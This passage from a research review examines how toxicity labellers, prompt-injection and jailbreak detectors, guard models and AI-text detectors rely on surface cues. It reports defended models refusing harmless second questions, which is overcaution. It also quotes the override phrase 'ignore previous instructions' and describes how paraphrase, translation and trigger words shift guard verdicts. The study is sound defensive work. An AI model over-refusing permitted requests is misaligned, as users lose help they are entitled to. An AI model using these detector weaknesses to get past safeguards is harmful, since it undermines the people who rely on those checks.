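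The reverse edit seems to contradict the others, but who "you" refers to may explain why. Removing "you" lowered Haiku's flag rate by 8.9 points in deep replies but only 2.9 in opening comments, although both contained about two second-person words on average. Yue and Vance's explanation is that "you" deep in a thread usually means the person being answered, while in an opening comment it may more often mean people in general. The reverse edit puts "you" wherever "they" happened to be, so it doesn't reproduce that difference. If this is right, Haiku responds to comments that address a particular person, and "you" is just the most visible sign that a comment does so.

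The pronoun explains much less of Haiku's overall over-flagging. Across the whole sample, the edit lowered Haiku's false positive rate only from 18.8% to 15.8%, still more than twice a single rater's 6.5%. In the smaller set of edited texts, the edit also lowered the flag rate for toxic comments from 74.0% to 65.1%, so Haiku relies partly on "you" even when its label is correct.

### Changing the instructions or the model

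Yue and Vance tried to correct this by telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, but its false rise grew by 0.26 points per level. Letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83. The wording of the question could also have contributed, since it defines a toxic comment as one likely to make "you" leave a discussion, but rewording the instructions without the second person made no clear difference.

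Flagging too many comments does not fully explain the false rise. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged only as many as the crowd had, a false rise of 0.39 points per level remained.

All seven language models tested over-flag second-person comments. At the crowd's flag rate, each flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words between 3.3 and 5.1 times as often as those with none. The resulting false rise with reply depth varied by model, and Google's Gemma 3 27B showed no clear rise. In the earlier table, Detoxify's false positive rate also more than tripled, but the increase was only about six percentage points, too small to create a clear rise with depth. An auditor should therefore report a cue's effect in percentage points as well as a ratio.

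The over-flagging also occurs outside news sites. On Reddit, Wikipedia talk pages and the social network Gab, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" between 2.9 and 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it, even when prompted with the question given to each dataset's labellers. But in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages contain "you", the word didn't raise Haiku's false positive rate.

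### Why agreement with human labels hid the bias

Before using a model to label a large collection, researchers usually compare its labels with a few hundred human ones. A common summary is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of comments on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The calculation needs only four numbers: how many toxic and non-toxic comments the model flagged, and how many of each it didn't. These numbers contain no information about where in a conversation the mistakes occur.

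Suppose comments are spread evenly across depths 0 to 6, 10% of the comments at each depth are toxic, and the model catches 80% of the toxic ones. The second row below is Yue and Vance's example. The other rows have the same number of mistakes in different places.

| False positive rate from depth 0 to depth 6 | Flagged at depth 0 | Flagged at depth 6 | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% throughout | 15.2% | 15.2% | 0.58 |
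| 5% rising to 11% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 0.58 |
| 11% falling to 5% | 17.9% | 12.5% | 0.58 |

A researcher would conclude that toxicity is constant, rising or falling, depending on which model did the labelling, even though kappa would be the same for each model.

Yue and Vance prove a general version. Let $L(Z)$ be the change in toxicity per level according to human labels and $L(Y)$ the change according to the model. Let TPR and FPR be the shares of toxic and non-toxic comments that the model flags. Then

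$$L(Y) - L(Z) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} - 1)\,L(Z) + S_{\mathrm{FP}} + S_{\mathrm{TP}},$$

where $S_{\mathrm{FP}}$ measures how far the false positives follow depth and $S_{\mathrm{TP}}$ does the same for the correctly flagged comments. If the mistakes have nothing to do with depth, the last two terms are zero on average. The first term then only flattens the true trend, provided the model flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. For Haiku, the three terms are 0.06, 0.94 and 0.04 points per level, so nearly all of the distortion comes from false positives that become more common with depth. The four counts behind kappa determine the TPR and FPR but neither $S_{\mathrm{FP}}$ nor $S_{\mathrm{TP}}$.

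Even very high agreement with the crowd therefore doesn't determine whether a model's labels will show toxicity rising or falling with depth. If a model flags as many news comments as the crowd and has a kappa of 0.9, its labels could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Among real models, with ratings from 0 to 100, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26), but Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling.

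Kappa still gave a reason for caution, since Haiku's original labels scored only 0.25, well below a single rater's 0.43. Classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a trend in these tests. Haiku's low kappa indicated that its labels were poor, but it didn't show that they would create a false trend or that "you" was involved. An auditor can find that out by taking the comments that people consider non-toxic and calculating the false positive rate separately for each depth, or for each number of second-person words.

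### Why showing the parent comment didn't help

Haiku and the crowd raters had seen each comment on its own. When the prompt also included the parent, meaning the comment being answered, Haiku flagged 31% of replies, up from 22%, and its false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. One might expect the opposite, since seeing the parent could help a model treat "you" as a normal part of replying.

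Context affected people differently. In a separate set of 9,903 replies, raters who saw the parent comment labeled 1.2% toxic, while the original raters labeled 7.2% toxic. The share labeled toxic by raters who saw the parent did not rise with depth in the thread.

Yue and Vance tested whether the pronoun was still responsible, using replies where either the reply or its parent contained a second-person word. Rewriting the pronouns in the reply removed 15% of Haiku's false rise, and rewriting them in both comments removed 25%. Most of what remained came from exchanges in which both comments addressed someone. In those exchanges, Haiku's false positive rate rose from 36% one level down to 50% five or more levels down before the edits, and from 30% to 41% after them.

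The rewriting experiment shows that second-person words cause only part of Haiku's over-flagging. Without it, they would have looked like almost the whole explanation, because comparing only replies with the same numbers of these words in both comments removes over 90% of the rise in false positives. The number of these words does identify the exchanges that Haiku over-flags. Haiku may be responding to other signs of an argument between two people, such as repeated disagreement, though nobody has tested this with edits.

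### Is direct address simply harsher?

Haiku might be right to treat "you" as a warning sign. An insult is arguably worse when it is aimed at someone in the conversation, and earlier research linked direct address to discussions that later turn hostile. Some of the flagged comments support this view, such as "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic but many readers would. Changing "you" to "they" makes it an insult about somebody else, which might be less likely to drive a participant away.

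The human raters' judgments suggest that any real difference is much smaller than the difference in Haiku's flags. The raters' false positive rate rises by about 4 points between comments without "you" and comments with four or more, while Haiku's rises by 39. Haiku's rise was just as strong among comments in which no rater had reported toxicity, an insult or anything similar. It flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. Subtle rudeness that crowd raters tend to miss could explain some of these flags, but raters who saw the parent comment, and so knew whom each reply addressed, found no rise with depth either.

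The weak point is that no people rated the edited comments, so nobody checked whether Sonnet preserved the level of politeness as instructed. Having new raters judge either the "you" version or the third-person version of each comment would show how much of Haiku's response is justified. People's ratings probably wouldn't change much, because a comment with four raters counted as clearly non-toxic only if none of them had called it toxic. New raters would probably flag a few of these comments, but the whole effect would be justified only if their flag rate fell by almost nine points when "you" was removed, as Haiku's did.

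## What rewriting shows about jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors learn from known attacks, many of which use the same few phrases and layouts. A detector could learn the phrases instead of the intent, much as toxicity filters learn to respond to "you". Researchers have tested for this mainly by counting how many harmless texts the detectors flag.

### The attacks and the defences

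A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model give harmful help it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction meant to override the developer's instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions" in an email the model has to summarise. It can come from the user or from material the model retrieves.

External filters are usually small classifiers that check a prompt before it reaches the language model. Their developers train them on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) notes that most of this data is private. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models fine-tuned to judge a prompt or answer against a written policy. The policy is part of their input, so users can replace it. However, *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues) found that these models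 overfit the policies used in training.

Other defences retrain the language model. *StruQ* (2024) separates the developer's prompt from outside data and trains the model to prioritize the prompt. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers to injected prompts. These defended models don't produce a score. Their error on a harmless prompt is failing to answer it, whereas an external filter's error is flagging it.

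### A harmless second question

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two language models, Llama-3 and Mistral, with and without StruQ and SecAlign training. They put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and told the model to answer both. A question counted as refused if they could not extract an answer to it. These are the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

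| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the defended models refused 34% to 74% of second questions, but at most 14% of first ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt.

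The rise from 4% to 90% for Llama-3 calls for some caution because, according to the appendix, the original models received each question on its own, so their figures may not come from two-question prompts. Comparing the two positions within one defended model avoids this problem, and the gap is still 84 points. In a further test with 173 prompts of five questions each, the original Mistral kept answering at every position, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

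The layout of the Llama-3 prompts is a bigger problem. They put the second question in a section labelled "input", which defences of this type normally use for outside data. Some of the 90% may therefore be the defence working as designed, although the developer's prompt did ask for both answers. Mistral's prompts put both questions in a single instruction, so its 62% and 90% are better evidence that position itself matters.

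"Refused" also covers several kinds of failure. A model that stopped writing after the first answer would count as refusing the second question, and the defended models did write shorter answers. The test shows that these models often drop later questions, but not that they mistake those questions for attacks.

### Unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues also argue that defended models do worse on topics missing from their training data. Llama-3's average accuracy on three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively.

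The paper describes these as results for single questions, but five of the six averages match the two-question test to within rounding. The averages therefore seem to include all the second questions that the models dropped. The paper also made no comparison with familiar topics.

Accuracy on the first questions is a better measure of the loss. Llama-3 answered 68% of these MMLU questions correctly without a defence, 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. Mistral's accuracy fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence, though it refused almost none of the questions. Defence training probably reduced accuracy, but retraining on any topic could have done the same.

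### Harmless prompts with trigger words

Words such as "ignore" are common in attacks, but people also use them in ordinary requests. For example, the filter ProtectAIv2 flagged "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an injection.

Li and Liu built a test set of such prompts, called NotInject. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked that all were harmless. The last column below gives the false positive rate on ordinary requests from another dataset, WildGuard.

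| Detector | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 25% |
| LakeraGuard | 10% | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| PromptGuard | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Deepset | 95% | 93% | 96% | 49% |
| Fmops | 95% | 95% | 94% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 4% | 14% | 21% | 16% |

PromptGuard flagged nearly every ordinary request too, so its result is almost no evidence about trigger words. The increase for ProtectAIv2 from one trigger to two is more informative, but the prompts with more triggers also differ in subject. Of the one-trigger prompts, 16 are technical, compared with 41 of the three-trigger ones.

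Guard models that screen for all kinds of harmful content react less to triggers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate of IBM's Granite model rose from 1.8% with one trigger to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 benign prompts in Li and Liu's test, but it caught only 28% of the attacks.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, put NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, including ones for travel and Python programming. The Deepset detector flagged 17% of the travel requests and all of the Python ones, while ProtectAIv2 flagged 82% of the travel requests but only 27% of the Python ones. The trigger words alone can't explain these differences, so the surrounding text must matter too.

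Two of the *CAPTURE* results are hard to believe. Fmops flagged none of the harmless requests, although it had flagged about 94% of NotInject. InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests in five domains and missed at least 98% of the attacks. InjecGuard flagged only 13% of NotInject, which contains the usual trigger words, so responding only to those words is an unlikely explanation, even though Kholkar and Ahuja wrote the attacks to avoid them. Reversed labels for these two detectors would explain most of both results, but the paper mentions no such error.

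Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors on data from their own pipeline. These detectors flagged at most 2.1% of the harmless requests in the three domains tested, but 21% of the prompts in NotInject.

### Taking the trigger words out

Neither dataset contains the same prompt with and without its trigger words. Li and colleagues supplied this comparison by deleting the triggers from NotInject's 113 three-trigger prompts:

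| Filter | Other harmless prompts flagged | Flagged with triggers | Flagged after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

LakeraGuard flagged the trigger prompts 49 percentage points more often than other harmless prompts, but deleting the triggers lowered its flagging rate by only 11 points. Most of the difference must come from something else in the prompts, such as their technical subjects or GPT-4o-mini's style. For ProtectAIv2, the triggers account for 30 points of a 40-point difference. These figures may be inaccurate, because deleting three words can leave a broken sentence, and the researchers don't report deleting three other words for comparison.

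LakeraGuard had flagged only 20% of the same prompts in Li and Liu's earlier test. It is a commercial service, so its owner may have changed it between the two tests.

Li and colleagues also describe a test with a proper placebo edit, in which they insert a trigger such as "override" into one copy of a harmless prompt and a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech into another. They report that the random terms did not increase refusals, but they give no figures. Their published results come from the NotInject prompts, not from pairs like these.

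In a related test, the defended models classified each prompt as an injection or not. The original Llama-3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 7.1% of those with triggers. The rates were 0.7% and 12.4% with StruQ, and 0% and 15.9% with SecAlign. For Mistral, adding triggers changed the rate from 0.9% to 2.7% without a defence, from 11.0% to 15.0% with StruQ, and from 0.1% to 0% with SecAlign. According to the paper's abstract, a single trigger raises false refusals by up to 50%, but only two external filters came close to that, and those results were for prompts with three triggers.

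### Checking every word on its own

Li and Liu found suspected cues in InjecGuard without writing any prompts, by giving the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the detector flagged one, they treated that token as a likely shortcut. This is an easy first check for any classifier that an auditor can query freely, but it misses cues that work only in combination.

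They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with them. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and it still caught about 77% of attacks. With 2,000 texts, the false positive rate fell to 7%, but the detector caught only 71% of attacks. Results on NotInject may overstate the method's benefit, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the test prompts in much the same way. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the detector.

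### Rewording a model's answers

Guard models also screen a language model's answers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos collected answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and had a language model paraphrase each answer several times. Six guard models scored each version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the label flip rate by the original answer's score.

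| Guard model | 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The percentages in the first column seem to come from very few answers, so they are weak evidence that a guard's confident "unsafe" is barely more reliable than a coin toss. The paper doesn't report how many answers each column contains, but 35.7% is 5 out of 14, 53.1% is 17 out of 32, and 60% could be as few as 3 out of 5. With 5 flips in 14 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 65%. The last column must be far larger, because a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers. The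 guards therefore rated most answers safe both before and after rewriting.

### Whether the paraphrases mean the same

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small model, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. People had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted very similar (at least 4 out of 5). Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 83% or more, but Pinneri and Louizos describe that filter as optional.

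The judge may do better on real paraphrases, since most of them probably preserve the original meaning. But those that don't will be overrepresented among the paraphrases that change the label. In one published pair, the guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so there was some reason for the scores to differ.

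The paper opens with a pair of refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. The second implies that the user's request was unsafe, while the first gives no reason, so the two would fail a mutual entailment check. But both are harmless refusals and should be labeled "safe", so the second score is still a false positive.

A set of handwritten refusals suggests that words like "unsafe" aren't enough to cause errors on their own. Across many user prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B gave an average score of 0.999 to a refusal that said "I cannot engage in harmful discussions" and then offered other help. The other refusals averaged at least 0.96. Yet after at least one prompt, most of them had a score that differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.9. The errors seem to come from rare combinations of prompt and answer, even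 though developers tell these guards to judge only the answer.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are a guard's scores for the paraphrases and $\hat{p}$ is a common target, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

To choose the target, they convert each score to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and check whether the results are skewed. The target is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and about the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. For scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.90, the target is 0.22 and the mean is 0.39. Using the mean as the target made the guards rate more answers as safe and lowered their accuracy on a human-labelled test.

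With the skew-based target, the average flip rate over the six guards fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +3.3 percentage points. The two ShieldGemma models still labelled only 49% of the test answers correctly, so their consistency is of little use. The target also comes from the guard's own scores, so this training can't correct the guard when it scores every paraphrase of an answer wrongly.

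The average flip rate is a poor summary because it weights the three columns equally, however few answers each contains. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same constant. This can't change any labels, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Yet ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell from 35% to 1%, only because answers moved from one column to another.

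A simple split at 0.5 avoids this problem. After training, all six guards had a lower flip rate on answers rated unsafe, but five had a higher flip rate on answers rated safe. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the rate fell from 79.5% to 36.8% on unsafe-rated answers and rose from 1.3% to 2.9% on safe-rated ones. If 40 answers were rated unsafe and 1,500 safe both before and after training, the number of flipped answers would rise from about 51 to 58.

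The results on unseen styles are mixed too. Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama and pirates. The flip rate among confidently unsafe answers fell for every guard. Among confidently safe answers, it fell for three guards and rose for three, including Granite Guardian 8B, where it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Rewording a text the guard may not use

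Rewording had much less effect in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, but that study changed a different part of the input. The guards judged an AI agent's next action, and the researchers reworded only the user's request.

The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, never changed its verdict when the researchers reworded the request, or in any of the 3,660 comparisons where they removed it completely. It could decide from the record of the agent's actions alone, so its stability on this test doesn't show that it understood the paraphrases. Before treating a low flip rate as good news, an auditor should delete the reworded text and check that the score changes.

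Translating the request had a larger effect on verdicts than rewording it in English. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the placebo did, and translation into Amharic changed them 4.4 points more often. A few requests accounted for much of the change. One guard blocked 12% of the actions that followed a request for a hotel in Paris, and 92% of the same actions when the request was in Turkish.

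## What rewriting shows about detectors of AI-written text

Toxicity and hostile instructions are in the text itself, but a detector has to infer from wording and layout whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so it can't avoid surface cues entirely. Some of these cues come from the way language models write, while others come from how the training data was assembled or from habits that many human writers share.

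### How the detectors work

Trained classifiers, many of them fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, learn from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. They can pick up any difference between the two sets, including differences that have nothing to do with writing.

Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use perplexity and related measures, because machine-written text is usually more predictable to a language model than human text. The simplest ones average the probability or rank that a model gives each word. Binoculars compares the predictions of two models, and Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of alternative wordings. These methods can't learn accidental patterns from labelled training data, but they can mistake plain, predictable human prose for machine output.

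### Telling the classes apart without reading a word

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from six benchmarks. They described each text by 27 surface features, such as its length, its average word length, and how often it contained punctuation, digits, capitals and line breaks. No feature identified a particular word. They then trained a logistic regression on these features to distinguish human from machine texts.

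The logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.997. Macro-F1 averages a detector's performance over the two classes, and a detector that always gives the same label scores 0.33 when the classes are equally large. On the three sets of arXiv preprint abstracts, the logistic regression scored at least 0.95, while the best of three full detectors reached 0.87. Four formatting features alone (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and long dashes) separated the arXiv classes with an AUROC of 0.94 or more.

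The cause was how the benchmarks' creators had collected the texts. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came from the models' APIs as unbroken blocks, with a median line length of about 480. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones, so searching for a double space classified the texts with 99% accuracy. A later version of the benchmark removed the difference in double spaces, but 91% of human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of machine ones.

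Three other sets had almost no difference in formatting, but their vocabulary separated the classes nearly perfectly, and average word length differed too. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style. Surface cues also help to separate the classes on benchmarks outside science. In *SV-Detect* (2026), a classifier that used simple counts of cues such as em dashes, bold type and "Furthermore" reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one such benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another.

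### Edits that change only the layout

Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the formatting of texts to test whether detectors rely on it. Their program first turns line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces and replaces curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. It then adds formatting back at the rates measured in either the human or the machine texts of the same set. A check confirms that every letter and digit is still there in the same order, and a machine-written abstract is still machine-written after reformatting.

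The main edit gives a machine-written text human formatting. The placebo edit gives the same text machine formatting, so it goes through the same program without moving towards the human class. Let $T$ be the machine texts that the detector originally flagged, $h(x)$ a text with human formatting and $m(x)$ the same text with machine formatting. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS), after subtracting the placebo, is

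$$\mathrm{ARS}_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[h(x)\text{ labelled human}]-\mathbf{1}[m(x)\text{ labelled human}]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, one detector flagged 183 of 500 machine-written abstracts. Its ARS was 0.579, so human formatting reversed about 106 more of those 183 decisions than machine formatting did.

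Because the ARS leaves out machine texts that the detector missed, it can exaggerate the effect for a weak detector. A weak detector may flag mainly the texts with the most typical machine formatting, and human formatting changes those the most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore also measured the average change in score over the set $M$ of all machine texts:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\bigl[s(m(x))-s(h(x))\bigr].$$

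The original's score cancels out, as it does in the double-rewrite method RATE.

### Three detectors and a reversed dataset

They tested three public detectors, none of which had been trained on these benchmarks. The first was released with HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT. OpenAI built the second to detect text from its early model GPT-2. The third, RADAR, was trained against a paraphraser that was itself trained to fool it. The first three columns of numbers below are averages over the arXiv sets.

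| Detector | Machine abstracts flagged | Net ARS | Net fall in score | Net ARS on reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 38% | 0.485 | 0.225 | −0.339 |
| GPT-2 detector | 44% | 0.307 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| RADAR | 27% | 0.115 | −0.004 | 0.035 |

The HC3 detector relies on formatting most. Across the three arXiv sets, human formatting reversed a net 42% to 58% of its correct decisions and lowered its average score by 0.20 to 0.27. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports these drops in score as the share of reversed decisions ("20–27%").

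RADAR's average score didn't fall, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it doesn't rely on formatting. But its labels were less stable, with a net ARS of 0.177 on one set, or about 20 of the 113 abstracts it had flagged. Human formatting probably lowered the scores of some abstracts that RADAR had flagged and raised the scores of some it had missed.

The last column comes from IDMGSP, a set of paper introductions in which the formatting difference is reversed: 24% of the machine texts contain line breaks and none of the human texts do. On this set, the HC3 detector's ARS became strongly negative, because machine formatting reversed 41.8% of its correct decisions and human formatting only 7.9%. The average score over all the machine texts moved in the same direction. If the ARS were only a product of which texts a weak detector flags, it could be too high but should never be negative. On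 CHEAT, where the two classes have almost the same formatting, the net ARS was close to zero.

The reversal is strong evidence that line breaks make the HC3 detector more likely to classify text as human. The reason is unclear, because the version with more line breaks changed more decisions in both cases. The detector may have learned that people's texts contain line breaks, or it may handle broken lines badly. The control doesn't confirm the result for the GPT-2 detector, whose ARS on the reversed set was almost zero. That detector had flagged 86% of the machine-written introductions, perhaps too confidently for layout to matter.

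The effect is also one-sided, since giving human texts machine formatting reversed at most 2% of any detector's correct decisions. This cue therefore matters to an auditor concerned about missed machine text, but it doesn't explain false accusations against human writers.

### Cleaning the format before training

Some classifiers can't use line breaks. DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, discards them and merges repeated spaces when it splits a text into tokens, while RoBERTa keeps both. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained the two models on the arXiv sets, RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.995 on test texts from the same set, and DeBERTa only 0.69 to 0.77. An auditor should check what a classifier's software removes before testing whether the classifier relies on it.

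RoBERTa's high scores did not carry over to other benchmarks. After training on arXiv abstracts, it scored 0.333 on four unrelated benchmarks because it gave every text the same label. Removing the formatting before training raised this to 0.652, still far below the scores that had made the detector look nearly perfect.

Averaged over all ten training sets, the benefit was smaller. Normalising the format lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 on its own benchmark from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised it on other benchmarks from 0.662 to 0.692. The gap between its own and other benchmarks shrank by a third, mostly because the score on its own benchmark dropped. By comparison, the scores of DeBERTa, whose input never included the removed formatting, barely changed.

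The 27-feature test takes little compute and can indicate reliance on formatting. The HC3 detector tended to have a higher ARS on sets where the test scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.94 over the ten sets. The test didn't predict how badly detectors trained on a set would do on other data, so a benchmark can pass it and still produce a detector that fails on new texts.

### Non-native writing

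Wording is harder to test than line breaks, because changing it can change many other things. In the best-known early experiment, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

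The two groups differed in age and subject as well as language, so Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT change the wording of the essays. It gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, closer to a native speaker's, and their average flag rate fell to 12%. It simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, and their flag rate rose to 57%.

The edit to the TOEFL essays is the more convincing evidence. The detectors rated these essays as more human after ChatGPT had written part of each one, so they must have been responding to something other than authorship. The rise for the American essays could partly reflect ChatGPT's involvement in writing them. A placebo edit, in which ChatGPT reworded those essays without simplifying them, would have measured how much of the rise came from that involvement.

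Later studies disagree about how often detectors mistake non-native writers' work for AI-written text. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native student writing across six studies, compared with 3.2% for native writing. But Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, found no such gap in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. The commercial detector GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Isley, Gaebler and Goel counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, which helps keep false positives low.

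Length may matter too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but the evidence for it was still anecdotal.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT. Two detectors flagged none as AI-written and the third flagged 4%. The results show that detectors have improved for established authors, but the test didn't measure their accuracy on non-native writing. High error rates from 2023 are a poor guide to current detectors, and an auditor can't assume that a low average error rate applies to writers unlike those in the test.

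### The same manuscript before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares documents by non-native speakers with versions corrected by human editors, so the author and subject are the same within each pair. The researchers obtained 135,389 pairs from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of them. About 105,000 pairs date from 2018 to 2022, so few could contain text from ChatGPT or later models.

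The table shows how editing affected six of the 13 detectors on these earlier pairs.

| Detector | Type | Average change in score | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | trained | −0.130 | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | trained | −0.044 | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| GPT-2 detector | trained | +0.018 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | predictability | +0.038 | 24.7% | 30.1% |
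| LastDE+ | predictability | +0.031 | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | predictability | +0.003 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After the same corrections, MAGE rated manuscripts as more human and Fast-DetectGPT rated them as more machine-written. Heavier editing had larger effects. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of the documents and 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes, so other differences between the edits or documents must matter more.

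The absolute flag rates are much less reliable than the changes in them. Four simple predictability methods flagged over 99% of the human manuscripts. Park and colleagues converted each method's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied the same threshold of 0.5 to all four. They had no machine-written manuscripts to test whether this threshold separated human from machine text, so the rates near 100% may only reflect a badly placed threshold. Another of their tables gives different rates for the same period, including 16.7% instead of 21.9% for MAGE before editing.

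The figures for RADAR and the GPT-2 detector are especially doubtful. Voznyuk and Grabovoy ran the same two detectors and found that each correctly recognised over 95% of human scientific texts. The two studies used different manuscripts, but a gap this large could also mean that Park and colleagues read these detectors' labels the wrong way round. If so, the changes in score for both detectors should have the opposite sign. The contrast between MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT doesn't depend on RADAR or the GPT-2 detector.

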